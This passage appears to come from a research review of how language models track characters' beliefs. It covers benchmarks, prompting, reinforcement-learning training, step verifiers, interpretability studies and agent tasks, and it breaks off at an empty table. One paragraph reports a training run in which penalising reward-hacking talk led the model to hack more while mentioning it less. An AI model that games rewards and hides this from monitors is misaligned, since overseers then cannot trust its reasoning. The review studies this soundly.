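The main comparison uses 500 questions from HOPTOM, in which every added name brings in a different event. The table gives the average accuracy of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. RecToM, a prompting method from Lei and colleagues, works through the names recursively.

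| Method | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% | 55.2% |
| TimeToM | 72.5% | 67.5% | 45.8% | 48.3% | 42.5% | 55.3% |
| RecToM | 74.5% | 64.8% | 49.0% | 45.0% | 41.3% | 54.9% |
| HOPTRACE | 91.8% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% | 76.6% |

Almost all of HOPTRACE's advantage is at third order and above. At second order, TimeToM did about as well. HOPTRACE also uses far fewer tokens, because it answers every question about a story from one record. It used about 4,200 tokens to answer nine questions, while TimeToM used 86,000 and RecToM used 165,000 to answer five.

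HOPTRACE still helped when the models could think at length before answering or writing the record. It reached 83.2% at fourth order and 85.8% at fifth, about 23 and 28 points above direct answers. However, a much simpler change helped Claude Opus 5.5 more. It scored 76.8% on the 500 questions with HOPTRACE, compared with the 89.2% it had reached just by choosing from seven options.

You and colleagues then removed one feature at a time and measured the average loss on all 900 questions about the narratives, including controls.

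| Change | Loss in accuracy |
|---|---|
| List who observed each event, without showing who knew about whose observation | 23.5 points |
| Step back through one person's belief after another, instead of searching the whole record again for each layer | 39.9 points |
| Have the language model apply the search rules instead of a program | 20.4 points |

Individual models differed widely from the last average. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as the program when they applied the rules themselves, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 29.2% and Gemini 3 Flash to 34.4%. The two stronger models can evidently carry out the search once they have the rules and a written record. When they answer directly, they may keep a worse record or not search in this way.

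The quality of the record limits HOPTRACE's accuracy. With the open model Gemma 4 31B, HOPTRACE raised the score on the full benchmark from 33.2% to 67.7%. With Qwen3-32B, the score rose only from 25.3% to 38.7%, and Qwen's records often left out observations that were one-sided or wrongly assumed. On a set of 90 questions, replacing the models' records with correct ones raised accuracy from 73.1% to 100%.

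That perfect score doesn't show that language models can reason from a correct record, because no language model had to draw a conclusion. The program searches by the same rules that You and colleagues used to certify the questions, so it should succeed whenever the record is correct. To test the models' own reasoning, researchers would have to give them the correct record and let them answer in their own way.

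Even so, the results suggest that the conclusion about bookkeeping doesn't apply to every test. Models got 44.8% of the HOPTOM questions wrong with step-by-step prompting and 23.4% wrong with HOPTRACE, in which they still wrote the records. Errors therefore fell by about half when the models no longer had to do the inference, although writing an explicit record may also have helped. FANToM leaves little to infer once a reader knows who heard what, whereas HOPTOM is designed to leave a good deal.

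### Matching and swapped reasons

All these methods assume that a model will use a correct intermediate statement well. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-ToM*, tested what happens when a correct statement appears next to the wrong answer. They studied Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that chooses from a list of options and gives a probability for each, rather than writing text.

For each question, another language model wrote one reason for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. On 249 questions that Jev had answered correctly in an earlier run, it scored 96.4% without these reasons and 99.0% when each reason appeared beside the answer it supported. Swapping the two reasons lowered its score to 25.3%. Irrelevant neutral text left the score at 96.8%, so the extra length did not cause the drop.

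Jev apparently preferred the option with the more convincing text beside it, without checking whether the text supported that option. The swapped version contained the same sentences as the matching one, so a reader who used them as evidence about the story could still have found the right answer. Doubtful answer keys don't explain the drop either. On 219 of the questions, at least two of three human annotators agreed on an answer, which always matched the key, and Jev scored 24.9% on these questions with swapped reasons.

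Jev did use some of the content of the reasons. On 1,554 questions that it had previously got wrong, it scored 10.0% without reasons and 71.0% with matching ones. It scored almost as well, at 69.4%, when the correct reason appeared beside every option, so that its placement could not indicate the answer. But the model that wrote the reasons had seen the answer key, so the reasons may have given away much of the answer.

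In another part of the study, Chung and colleagues prepared reasons for 2,958 other questions and had Jev choose among every possible pairing of an answer with a reason. Its accuracy on the answers was only 0.4 points lower than without reasons, even though 6.7% of outcomes changed from wrong to right and 7.1% from right to wrong. HOPTRACE must also have made some right answers wrong, since GPT-6 Sol answered 94% of HOPTOM's first-order questions correctly with step-by-step prompting and 89% with HOPTRACE. Because an average can hide such changes, studies of this kind should report how many answers the record corrected and how many it made wrong.

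A correct intermediate statement does not guarantee a correct answer either. All eight models that chose from these pairings (Jev and seven others) picked the right reason with a wrong answer more often than the right answer with a wrong reason. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were 23.8% and 13.0%, respectively.

Finally, the researchers asked Jev to predict what a character would do, and tested whether it helped to also ask what the character believed or was aware of.

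| What Jev received | Questions from BigToM | Questions from SimpleToM |
|---|---|---|
| The original question | 92.0% | 65.0% |
| Also the related question, without an answer | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Also its own answer to the related question | 97.5% | 88.5% |
| Also the opposite answer | 97.0% | 75.5% |

Most of the gain came from showing Jev the related question without an answer. On BigToM, it made almost no difference whether Jev then received its own answer or the opposite one. On SimpleToM the answer did matter, but the correct one was always "no", and giving Jev "no" every time led to the same choices as giving it its own answers. A statement about a character's belief can therefore improve a prediction by drawing attention to the belief, even if the model makes little use of what the statement says. The same could be true of a supplied record of events. Researchers could test this by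 putting a deliberate error in the record, such as listing Kailey among those who heard about the dog, and checking whether the model's answer changes.

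## Selecting and training models by final answers or by intermediate steps

Researchers also use test scores to train models, or to choose among a model's replies. A model may then learn to raise its score without getting better at tracking beliefs. If only the final answer counts, a shortcut to the right answer scores as well as sound reasoning. Scoring the intermediate steps prevents some shortcuts, but a model may then learn to write steps that score well but have little to do with how it chooses its answer.

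### Rewarding the final answer

In reinforcement learning on final answers, a model writes several replies to each question, and a program scores each reply by whether its answer is correct. Training then makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely, regardless of their reasoning.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained five versions of the open model Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, in this way. They used 2,000 questions from Hi-ToM's story generator, none above third order, and 1,200 from ExploreToM. They scored each reply on whether its answer was correct and whether its reasoning and answer were in the right places, but did not check the reasoning itself. A reply gained 3 points if both the answer and the format were right, lost 1 if only the answer was wrong, and lost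 3 if the format was wrong.

For comparison, they used supervised fine-tuning to train the same models to give the correct answer without reasoning. The table shows accuracy on 600 new fourth-order questions.

| Model | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| 3 billion | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
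| 7 billion | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |
| 7 billion, long-context version | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

GPT-4o, a far larger model, scored 46.2%. After training, even the smallest Qwen model scored much higher, although its training included no fourth-order questions.

### Whether the written reasoning stayed meaningful

As accuracy rose, the models with up to 3 billion parameters wrote less and less, a pattern Lu and colleagues call "reasoning collapse." The 1.5-billion-parameter model's replies became 88% shorter while its score on the original Hi-ToM questions rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. In one published example, the smallest model copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions and then gave the correct answer. The 7-billion-parameter models kept writing full explanations.

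The 3-billion-parameter model is a less clear case. Its replies got shorter, but GPT-4.1 rated their reasoning higher after training (0.60 out of 1, up from 0.42). The long-context model's rating rose from 0.52 to 0.72. GPT-4.1 had the correct answers, so its ratings may have favored reasoning that reached them.

Lu and colleagues also gave the models' reasoning to GPT-4o-mini to see whether the reasoning was useful. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8% with the long-context model's reasoning, and to 76.2% with the 3-billion-parameter model's. When they removed the last sentence of the reasoning, which often contained the answer, accuracy fell to 77.3% and 55.8%.

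But removing the last sentence doesn't always hide the answer. In the example with the copied placeholder, Ella leaves while a tomato is in a red envelope. Others then move it around, and William finally puts it back in the envelope. The question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is. The long-context model wrote three times before its last sentence that Ella thinks it is in the red envelope, which is the correct answer. The tomato is also actually there, so the smallest model could have answered correctly just by tracking the tomato's location.

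### Why such small models did so well

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, attribute these results to flaws in the questions. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules for answering the questions in each of eight collections, then tested the rules as programs. A collection failed if any rule beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points, or if superficial features such as the length of an option predicted the answer too well. ToMi, Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM all failed. In ExploreToM, 58% of the questions are about a room, and naming the only or most prominent room in the story is correct 98% of the time.

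For Hi-ToM, Zhong and colleagues report that a simple rule, answering with the object's location at the time the outermost character leaves, is right on 99% of third- and fourth-order questions. That figure is hard to reconcile with an audit by You and colleagues, in which only 85% of fourth-order answers matched either the real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question. The rule also fails on the tomato story, where it wrongly answers "red bucket" because the tomato is there when Gracie, the outermost character, leaves.

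A slightly different rule works there, which is to name the place where the object was when the first of the named characters left. The rule gives the correct answer whenever everyone starts together, people leave one at a time and don't return, and nobody talks about the object afterwards. It takes hardly any more work with four names than with three, which could explain why training on third-order questions carried over so well to fourth-order questions.

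### Training on questions without known shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues then trained models on the four collections that passed their audit. OpenToM contains stories, ToMATO contains conversations, and MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM add video. The table shows the results for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. OpenToM's attitude questions ask how a character feels about something that happened.

| Training | What earned reward | OpenToM, first order | OpenToM, second order | OpenToM, attitude | ToMATO |
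|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.7% | 45.7% | 36% | 67.5% |
| Supervised | No reward: the model learned to produce the correct answer | 95.0% | 77.3% | 65% | 87.9% |
| Reinforcement, no written reasoning | 1 point for a correct answer | 92.7% | 79.0% | 36% | 87.1% |
| Reinforcement, written reasoning | 1 point for a correct answer, 1 for including reasoning and an answer in the right format | 95.0% | 87.7% | 76% | 90.0% |

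Writing out the reasoning made no difference on first-order questions beyond what supervised training achieved, but it added about 9 to 10 points on second-order questions. The reward did not depend on the reasoning itself, so the benefit came from being able to reason before answering.

In a further test, the models trained only on first-order questions and then answered second-order ones. On OpenToM, accuracy was 74.3% after reinforcement learning with reasoning and 65.3% after supervised training. On ToMATO, the figures were 84.8% and 81.7%. The model trained by reinforcement learning with reasoning had scored 95.0% on OpenToM's first-order questions, so its learning transferred only partly. The drop also suggests that the questions can't be answered with a shortcut like the one for Hi-ToM, which would have worked equally well at both orders.

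Models trained with reinforcement learning also lost less accuracy in new settings than models given supervised training. When Zhong and colleagues moved OpenToM's household stories to a hospital, a museum and an airport, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 88.2% after reinforcement learning and from 83.1% to 76.0% after supervised training. When they replaced the apartment in MMToM-QA with places such as a medieval castle and outer space, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 80.9% after reinforcement learning and from 74.3% to 67.0% after supervised training.

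The rewritten OpenToM stories kept the same underlying logic, so they could reveal memorisation of household details but not reliance on the structure of the story. A stricter test altered a word or two to change the correct answer, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". This lowered accuracy on OpenToM by 7.9 points for models trained with reinforcement learning and by 17.1 points for models given supervised training.

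These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the supervised models were trained without examples of reasoning and with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) only a twentieth as large. Supervised training on good examples of written reasoning would be a fairer comparison, though Zhong and colleagues point out that such examples are expensive to collect.

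The choice of training questions strongly affected the model's reasoning. Two judge models rated its logical consistency at 8.3 out of 10 after the model was trained on OpenToM, up from 4.2 before. After training on ExploreToM with the same reward, the rating for logic fell from 4.5 to 1.0, while the rating for faithfulness to the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8. Faithfulness rose because the replies contained almost no reasoning that could contradict the story. Rewarding faithfulness alone would therefore encourage replies with little reasoning.

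About half of the genuine mistakes that remained after training on OpenToM and ToMATO came from losing track of a character or object, for example by treating a second-order question as first-order. In about 15%, the model reasoned correctly but chose the wrong option. Zhong and colleagues tried giving the model an extra point if it correctly stated, for every layer of the question, whose mind it concerned and what the thought was about. This raised accuracy from 89.1% to 90.6% on OpenToM and from 90.0% to 91.9% on ToMATO. The extra point checks one part of the model's intermediate work, its reading of the question, but doesn't check the beliefs it attributes to each character.

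### Rewarding a rule without checking it

A model may know what a character believes but fail to use that when predicting what the character will do. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by having models write an if–then rule before answering. In one story, Noah leaves the patio while a sweater is in a bucket, and Hannah then moves the sweater to the pantry. A good rule would be that if Noah left before Hannah moved the sweater, he will look where he last saw it.

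They compared four kinds of training. The table gives the average accuracy of five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

| Training | What it trained or rewarded | Hi-ToM | ToMi | BigToM | OpenToM | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answer | Producing the correct answer | 32.0% | 74.0% | 82.5% | 78.1% | 66.7% |
| Supervised, rule | Producing a rule written by GPT-5-mini, then the correct answer | 31.3% | 60.6% | 84.0% | 69.6% | 61.4% |
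| Reinforcement, free reasoning | 2 points for a correct answer, 0.5 for the right format | 35.3% | 71.4% | 87.2% | 74.1% | 67.0% |
| Reinforcement, rule | The same points, but the format required a rule containing "if" | 47.0% | 82.6% | 91.2% | 76.3% | 74.2% |

Both kinds of reinforcement learning deducted 2 points for a wrong answer and 0.5 for a wrong format. Reasoning with rules scored 7.2 points higher than free reasoning and used about half as many tokens. Supervised training to copy GPT-5-mini's rules, by contrast, lowered average accuracy.

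However, most of the advantage may come from extra supervised training rather than from the rules. Before reinforcement learning, the models in the rule condition were briefly trained on up to 100 example rules and answers for each collection, while the models that reasoned freely were not. Without this training, rules beat free reasoning by only 0.84 points, and adding it gained another 5.95 points. To find out whether rules are better than free reasoning, Oh and colleagues would need to give both groups comparable supervised training.

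The reward also didn't depend on whether a rule made sense. For the story about the sweater, the smallest model wrote that if Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket. For another story, it inferred what a software engineer believed about her code from the fact that she noticed some donuts. It answered both questions correctly. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a model can earn a high reward with an uninformative rule.

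Rules from models with at least 3 billion parameters usually improved GPT-4o-mini's answers, while those from smaller models made them worse. The larger models' rules therefore contained something useful, but sometimes this was just the answer, as in one rule that ended with the statement that Noah will look in the bucket.

### Scoring every step with a verifier

None of these rewards checked whether the model had the right belief after each event. DEL-ToM does check this, but Wu and colleagues use the result to choose among a model's replies, not to train it. The method has four steps:

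1. GPT-4o-mini reasons through 20,000 stories from Hi-ToM's generator. Each of its reasoning steps gets the label 1 if it matches the belief calculated with dynamic epistemic logic, and 0 if it does not.
2. These labels train a second model, the verifier, to score a step between 0 and 1 according to how likely it is to be correct. The verifier is a version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters.
3. A small model that has had no training on these labels answers a new question up to 1,024 times, writing out its reasoning each time.
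4. The verifier scores every step, and a program combines the scores to select an answer.

For a step with label y and score f, the verifier's training minimises

−[y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)]

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the step is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong, so the verifier learns to avoid confident mistakes.

Wu and colleagues tried four ways of combining step scores into a score for the whole reply. If the steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the last score is 0.9 and the average is 0.73, so the reply looks sound by either measure. The lowest score is 0.2 and the product is 0.15, because one doubtful step greatly reduces both.

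The program then adds up the scores of all the replies that give the same answer, and selects the answer with the highest total:

ŷ = argmax over y of Σᵢ 1(yᵢ = y) × score(sᵢ)

Here yᵢ and sᵢ are the answer and the reasoning in reply i, and 1(yᵢ = y) is 1 if the reply gives answer y and 0 otherwise. If six replies give "drawer" and score 0.1 each, while four give "table" and score 0.4 each, "drawer" gets 0.6 and "table" gets 1.6, so "table" is chosen, whereas a majority vote would have chosen "drawer".

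### What the verifier achieved

The table compares a single reply with the verifier's selection on new Hi-ToM stories.

| Model | One reply | Selected by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 47.4% | 81.0% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 36.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.3% | 60.0% |

A majority vote did not improve accuracy, however many replies it included. Wu and colleagues attribute this to reasoning about minds being a dynamic, social process that counting answers cannot capture. A simpler explanation is that the models repeated the same mistakes. Voting corrects errors that vary from one reply to the next, but not a wrong answer that a model gives most of the time.

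The gains show that the small models often produced a correct answer but could not pick it out. They do not show that these models track beliefs well, because much of the ability may come from the verifier, which is larger than any model in the table and was trained on 20,000 stories of the same type. With the verifier, Llama3.2-1B answered 84.6% of third-order questions correctly but only 46.2% of questions about where the object really was, which should be much easier for a model that is following the story.

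The verifier also helped on Kosinski's hand-written tasks, which it had not been trained on. Average accuracy rose for all four models tested, for example from 84.4% to 89.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 18.1% to 40.6% for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-0.6B's average accuracy rose from 21.0% to 27.5%, but its accuracy on the false-belief stories fell from 14.5% to 12.5%.

Wu and colleagues had argued against final-answer scoring, but they used it to measure their own success. They do not report how often the selected reasoning was correct at every step, although their simulator could have calculated this. Their stories come from Hi-ToM's generator, and few of its deeply nested questions need a separate event for each layer. They report scores from the best of the four scoring methods, so the scores are somewhat inflated if they chose the method after seeing the results.

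The study does not compare its verifier with one trained only on whether the final answer was correct, so it does not show how much the step labels add. One result does favour checking every step. When Wu and colleagues weighted answers by score, using the lowest step score or the product of the step scores gave stable results as the number of replies grew, while using the last step's score or the average tended to do worse.

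### When the written steps become the target

If step scores can select good replies, they might also be used as rewards in training. The main worry is that this training could improve the model's text without improving its behaviour.

This has also happened in a setting unrelated to false-belief stories. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking, or earning reward in ways the designers did not intend, had accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less common, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning,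 the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

Google's model could avoid the penalty by leaving something out, whereas a model rewarded for correct belief steps would have to state correctly what John believes after each event, so it would need some way of working that out. But it could still choose its final answer by a shortcut, just as some of the models trained by Zhong and colleagues reasoned correctly and then picked the wrong option.

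Selecting replies carries a milder version of the same risk. DEL-ToM leaves the small model unchanged, so it cannot learn to exploit the verifier's errors. But if the verifier gives high scores to 1% of faulty replies, about ten in every thousand faulty replies will get high scores, and a program that picks the highest-scoring reply may choose one of them.

Researchers who train on step labels can guard against this by keeping some labels out of training. For example, they could reward a model for correct steps about John, then test it on what Mary and Alice believe in the same stories. If only the steps about John improved, the model would have learned to write what earned the reward without getting better at tracking what each character knows.

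## Evidence from inside the network

Some researchers examine the network itself because a model's output doesn't show which computation produced its answer. That output includes the answer, the written reasoning, and the probabilities the model assigns to the two locations.

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates through dozens of layers. Within each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones. The model uses the activations at the last position to choose its next word.

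Researchers mainly use two methods to study how a model reaches its answer. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from the model's activations, such as whether a character thinks the chocolate is in the drawer. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. The other is causal intervention, in which researchers change the activations and check whether the answer changes. They often copy activations from the model's run on one story into its run on another, choosing the two stories so that rival explanations predict different answers.

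### How a model looks up what Bob believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used interventions to study how models process stories with two characters. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one character believes is in one of the containers. If that character neither filled the container nor saw it being filled, the correct answer is "unknown".

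According to Prakash and colleagues, a model asked what Bob believes the bottle contains finds the answer in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of the marks for Bob and the bottle. At "coffee", it stores those for Carla and the cup.
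3. It carries the marks for the character and container in the question to the end of the prompt, and looks back for the drink with matching marks. This retrieves "first drink" but not yet the word "beer".
4. It looks back again for the first drink and retrieves "beer".

A language model reads the story before the question, so it helps if the model stores information in a form it can find later. Some researchers call each retrieval of that information a lookback.

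One experiment tested the last two steps with a pair of stories. In the first story, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. In the second, the correct answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the activations at the last position from the second story into the first. The model should then answer "tea" if the copied activations contain that word, or "beer", which is wrong for both stories, if they only indicate the first drink. In Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying after layer 56 produced "tea". The model therefore seems to retrieve the word between layers 52 and 56.

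A third lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." The model marks this sentence and later uses the mark to retrieve information about Carla, probably her place in the order. It can then answer that Bob believes the cup contains coffee. To test this, the researchers copied activations from a story in which one character can see the other into a story in which they cannot.

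| Where they copied activations | Layers at which "unknown" changed to the drink |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, changing only one place does not work, probably because the marks in the two places no longer match.

The same mechanism appeared in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Of 15 models, only these two and the model studied first scored above 80% both with and without sentences about who could see whom. None of the three consistently solved three-character stories with such sentences, so the evidence for the third lookback comes only from stories with two characters. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, so the results explain its successes better than its errors.

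A more important limitation is that nobody in these stories has a false belief. The drinks never change, so a character has either a correct belief or none. In the kitchen story, the chocolate has two locations, and the model must choose the one John last knew about. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same lookbacks on BigToM, which does include false beliefs. But they could not repeat every experiment there, and the model stored the marks in different parts of its activations.

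### Which paragraphs a nested answer depends on

You et al. studied how Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B answer the nested questions in HOPTOM. They prevented the question and answer from drawing on one paragraph of the story at a time and measured how much less likely the model's original answer became.

When a model answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that settles the full question typically made that answer more than 100,000 times less likely. Hiding a paragraph that settles only a shorter version of the question had little effect. Many wrong answers matched the answer to a shorter version, such as what Charlotte thinks Jack thinks. In these cases, the models had apparently used evidence for the wrong layer of belief. Hiding the paragraph that settles the shorter version had the largest effect in 81% of these errors for Gemma and 90% for Qwen, while hiding the paragraph that settles the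 full question made almost no difference.

The results for correct answers suggest that written reasoning could misrepresent how a model reaches its answer. An explanation might go through the characters one by one, but these models, which answered directly, barely used the paragraphs that establish the intermediate beliefs. They may still have computed some of those beliefs while processing the story, because the researchers blocked attention to earlier text only from the question and answer.

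### Changing a few parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and unlike its activations, they stay the same from story to story. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that most affect answers to false-belief stories and their true-belief controls. They excluded those that also mattered most for predicting ordinary text, then replaced each remaining one with the average of the unselected parameters in the same part of the network. This changed at most 0.005% of the parameters in each part.

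The table shows the models' scores on Kosinski's stories before and after the change. It gives scores for the four versions of the transfer story and the average over these and four versions of the contents story.

| | False belief | No transfer | Character informed | Character present | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.0% → 20.0% | 63.0% → 50.5% | 73.0% → 50.5% | 23.5% → 25.0% | 61.7% → 49.0% |
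| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.5% → 12.5% | 62.5% → 42.5% | 70.0% → 55.0% | 57.5% → 32.5% | 66.9% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10.5% → 13.0% | 35.5% → 41.5% | 47.5% → 39.5% | 12.0% → 15.0% | 38.3% → 38.1% |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 60.5% → 62.5% | 65.5% → 77.0% | 77.5% → 78.5% | 28.0% → 32.5% | 61.8% → 63.4% |

The average fell by 0.1 to 23.4 points in all 14 models other than Jamba. Changing the same number of randomly chosen parameters had almost no effect. However, the researchers tried many numbers of parameters and reported the most damaging, so these drops are worst cases.

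The controls suggest that the damage extended beyond false-belief reasoning. In one control, the character has heard about the move, so the model should predict that the character will look in the new place. Llama-3-8B's score on this control fell by 22.5 points, almost as much as its false-belief score. A model that had lost only the ability to attribute false beliefs should still do well on this control.

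Most models also got worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and at MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects. Llama-3-8B's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts it, rose by about a fifth, although Wu, Guo and colleagues describe the effect on text prediction as marginal.

They trace the damage to rotary position embedding, a common way of encoding word positions. The change disrupted this encoding, and some attention heads then drew on the wrong words. Jamba does not use rotary position embedding, which may be why it was unaffected, but it differs from the other models in other ways too. In a news item from Stevens Institute of Technology, one of the researchers suggests that models use patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". A simpler interpretation is that a model that loses track of word positions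 has trouble with any question about a story, including questions about beliefs.

### Reading a belief without knowing whether the model uses it

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, used probes on an unexpected-transfer task set in a simple grid world. Two agents move between three rooms, and a closed door stops an agent from seeing what happens beyond it. Each scene has a true-belief and a false-belief version. The researchers gave each scene, with a statement about a belief, to a model that accepts video and text. A probe used the activations of each attention head to predict whether the statement was correct from an agent's point of view, or from that of an observer who saw everything.

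Many attention heads from the middle layers onwards contained enough information to separate the two points of view. Shifting the activations of the most informative heads in the direction found by the probes also improved the model's answers. This is better evidence than the probes alone, but an intervention can improve answers without reproducing what the model normally does.

A study of simpler text shows how a probe can mislead. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A probe applied at each colour word classified the colour as belief or reality with 100% accuracy. But the part of the activations that controlled which colour the model named worked almost the same way for both. An intervention trained to change answers about Anna's belief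 also changed answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of its full effect in the three main models.

Whether the model answered with the belief or the reality depended on activations at the end of the question. Copying part of those activations from a text about someone's belief made the model give the colour Anna believed instead of the real one, even though that text mentioned a different object and colour. Removing the part that selects belief lowered one model's accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero. So the probe had found real information about belief, but in a different place from the activations that determined which answer the model gave.

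Even a mechanism that the model does use may not be specific to minds. In an undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) found attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that track whether an earlier representation differs from the current state of the world. These heads influenced the answer whether the representation was a character's belief or an outdated photograph. Bloom and German noted that older autistic children pass the false-photograph task but fail Sally-Anne, whereas this model seems to use some of the same attention heads for both.

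### Steering mental-state features in CoSToM

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, then changed the features they had found. They used dialogues in which people negotiate over food, water and firewood or try to persuade each other, rather than unexpected-transfer stories. They had one copy of a model read a dialogue, then inserted that copy's activations from a single layer into a second copy, which answered questions about the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions.

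Activations from the earliest layers usually worked best. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the second copy identified the first negotiator's desires correctly 40.8% of the time using activations from layer 2, but only 2.4% of the time using those from layer 24. The researchers conclude that models encode mental states mainly in early layers, which seems to conflict with the results from the grid world. But early activations remain close to the words themselves, so the second copy may have inferred the mental states itself, which a simple probe is much less able to do.

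To steer the model, Li, Shi and Deng added small sets of trainable parameters to the first copy's early layers. They trained these until the second copy gave the correct mental-state labels, and left the original parameters unchanged. The score from layer 24 rose to 51.5%. When the two copies then wrote the next line in each of 100 negotiations, human judges rated their reasoning about mental states at 0.485 out of 1 with Llama-3 and 0.565 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.165 and 0.140 without steering.

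Steering therefore also improved answers it was not trained on. However, the training may have created new features, so this result does not show that the original models were already using them.

### Checking a step-level label

Researchers would need several kinds of evidence to show that the model's own computation matches the label "after event 4, John thinks: drawer" in the kitchen story.

After event 4, a probe trained on other stories should return "drawer" for John and "table" for Mary. It should also work with new wording and in true-belief controls, so that it cannot succeed just by detecting the first location. This may be difficult, because *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' representations of other people's beliefs change with irrelevant differences in wording.

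The reading for John should then change to "table" when Mary tells him about the move. Finally, researchers should replace the activations for John's belief with those from a matched story in which he watched the move. If the model uses these activations, its answer about John should change to "table", but its answer about where Alice thinks John believes the chocolate is should stay the same unless she also saw him watching.

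*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses part of this approach with an AI agent in a grid world. At every decision, probes estimate what the agent's activations represent about where it is, whether it has a key and what state a door is in. The researchers also ask the agent about these things separately. The same comparison could test what a model represents about John after each event, although the study covers only the agent's beliefs about its own surroundings.

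However, a model may not yet represent John's belief after event 4. If it uses lookbacks, it may store who saw what and compute John's belief only when asked about it. In that case, a failed probe would not show that the model had made a mistake. Researchers would need to check whether it had stored the right information about each event and retrieved the right part for the question.

To check written reasoning, researchers could also put a deliberate error in the model's steps, such as "John thinks: table", as they could with a supplied record of events. If the answer stays the same, the model probably had another way to reach it. If the answer changes, they could trace whether the later activations draw on that sentence or on the story. The experiments described here mostly used short, templated texts and direct answers from models much smaller than today's leading ones. Outside researchers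 generally cannot examine the activations of closed models, so the developers would have to do much of this work.

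## Tasks in which an agent must act on what others believe

Most of the tests so far ask a model what a character believes or where the character will look. An AI agent that works with others also has to choose its own actions based on what they believe. If John is about to look for the chocolate in the drawer, a helpful agent should tell him that Mary has moved it, unless he watched her do so. Researchers have begun to test such choices directly. They have found that some models describe a partner correctly but then act as if they had not, while others are better at choosing actions than at answering questions about the partner.

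### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguished literal from functional theory of mind, a distinction that later studies use. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, or to report the beliefs and intentions behind their actions. Functional theory of mind is the ability to respond well to a particular partner. *Agentic Large Language Models* also calls the difference the knowing–doing gap.

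Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward a model misses by not playing the best strategy against its partner:

regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the model's reward in round t, and r*ₜ is the reward the best strategy would have earned. In the simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, a player should soon settle on paper. A player who keeps choosing at random has an average regret of 1 point per round.

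| | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
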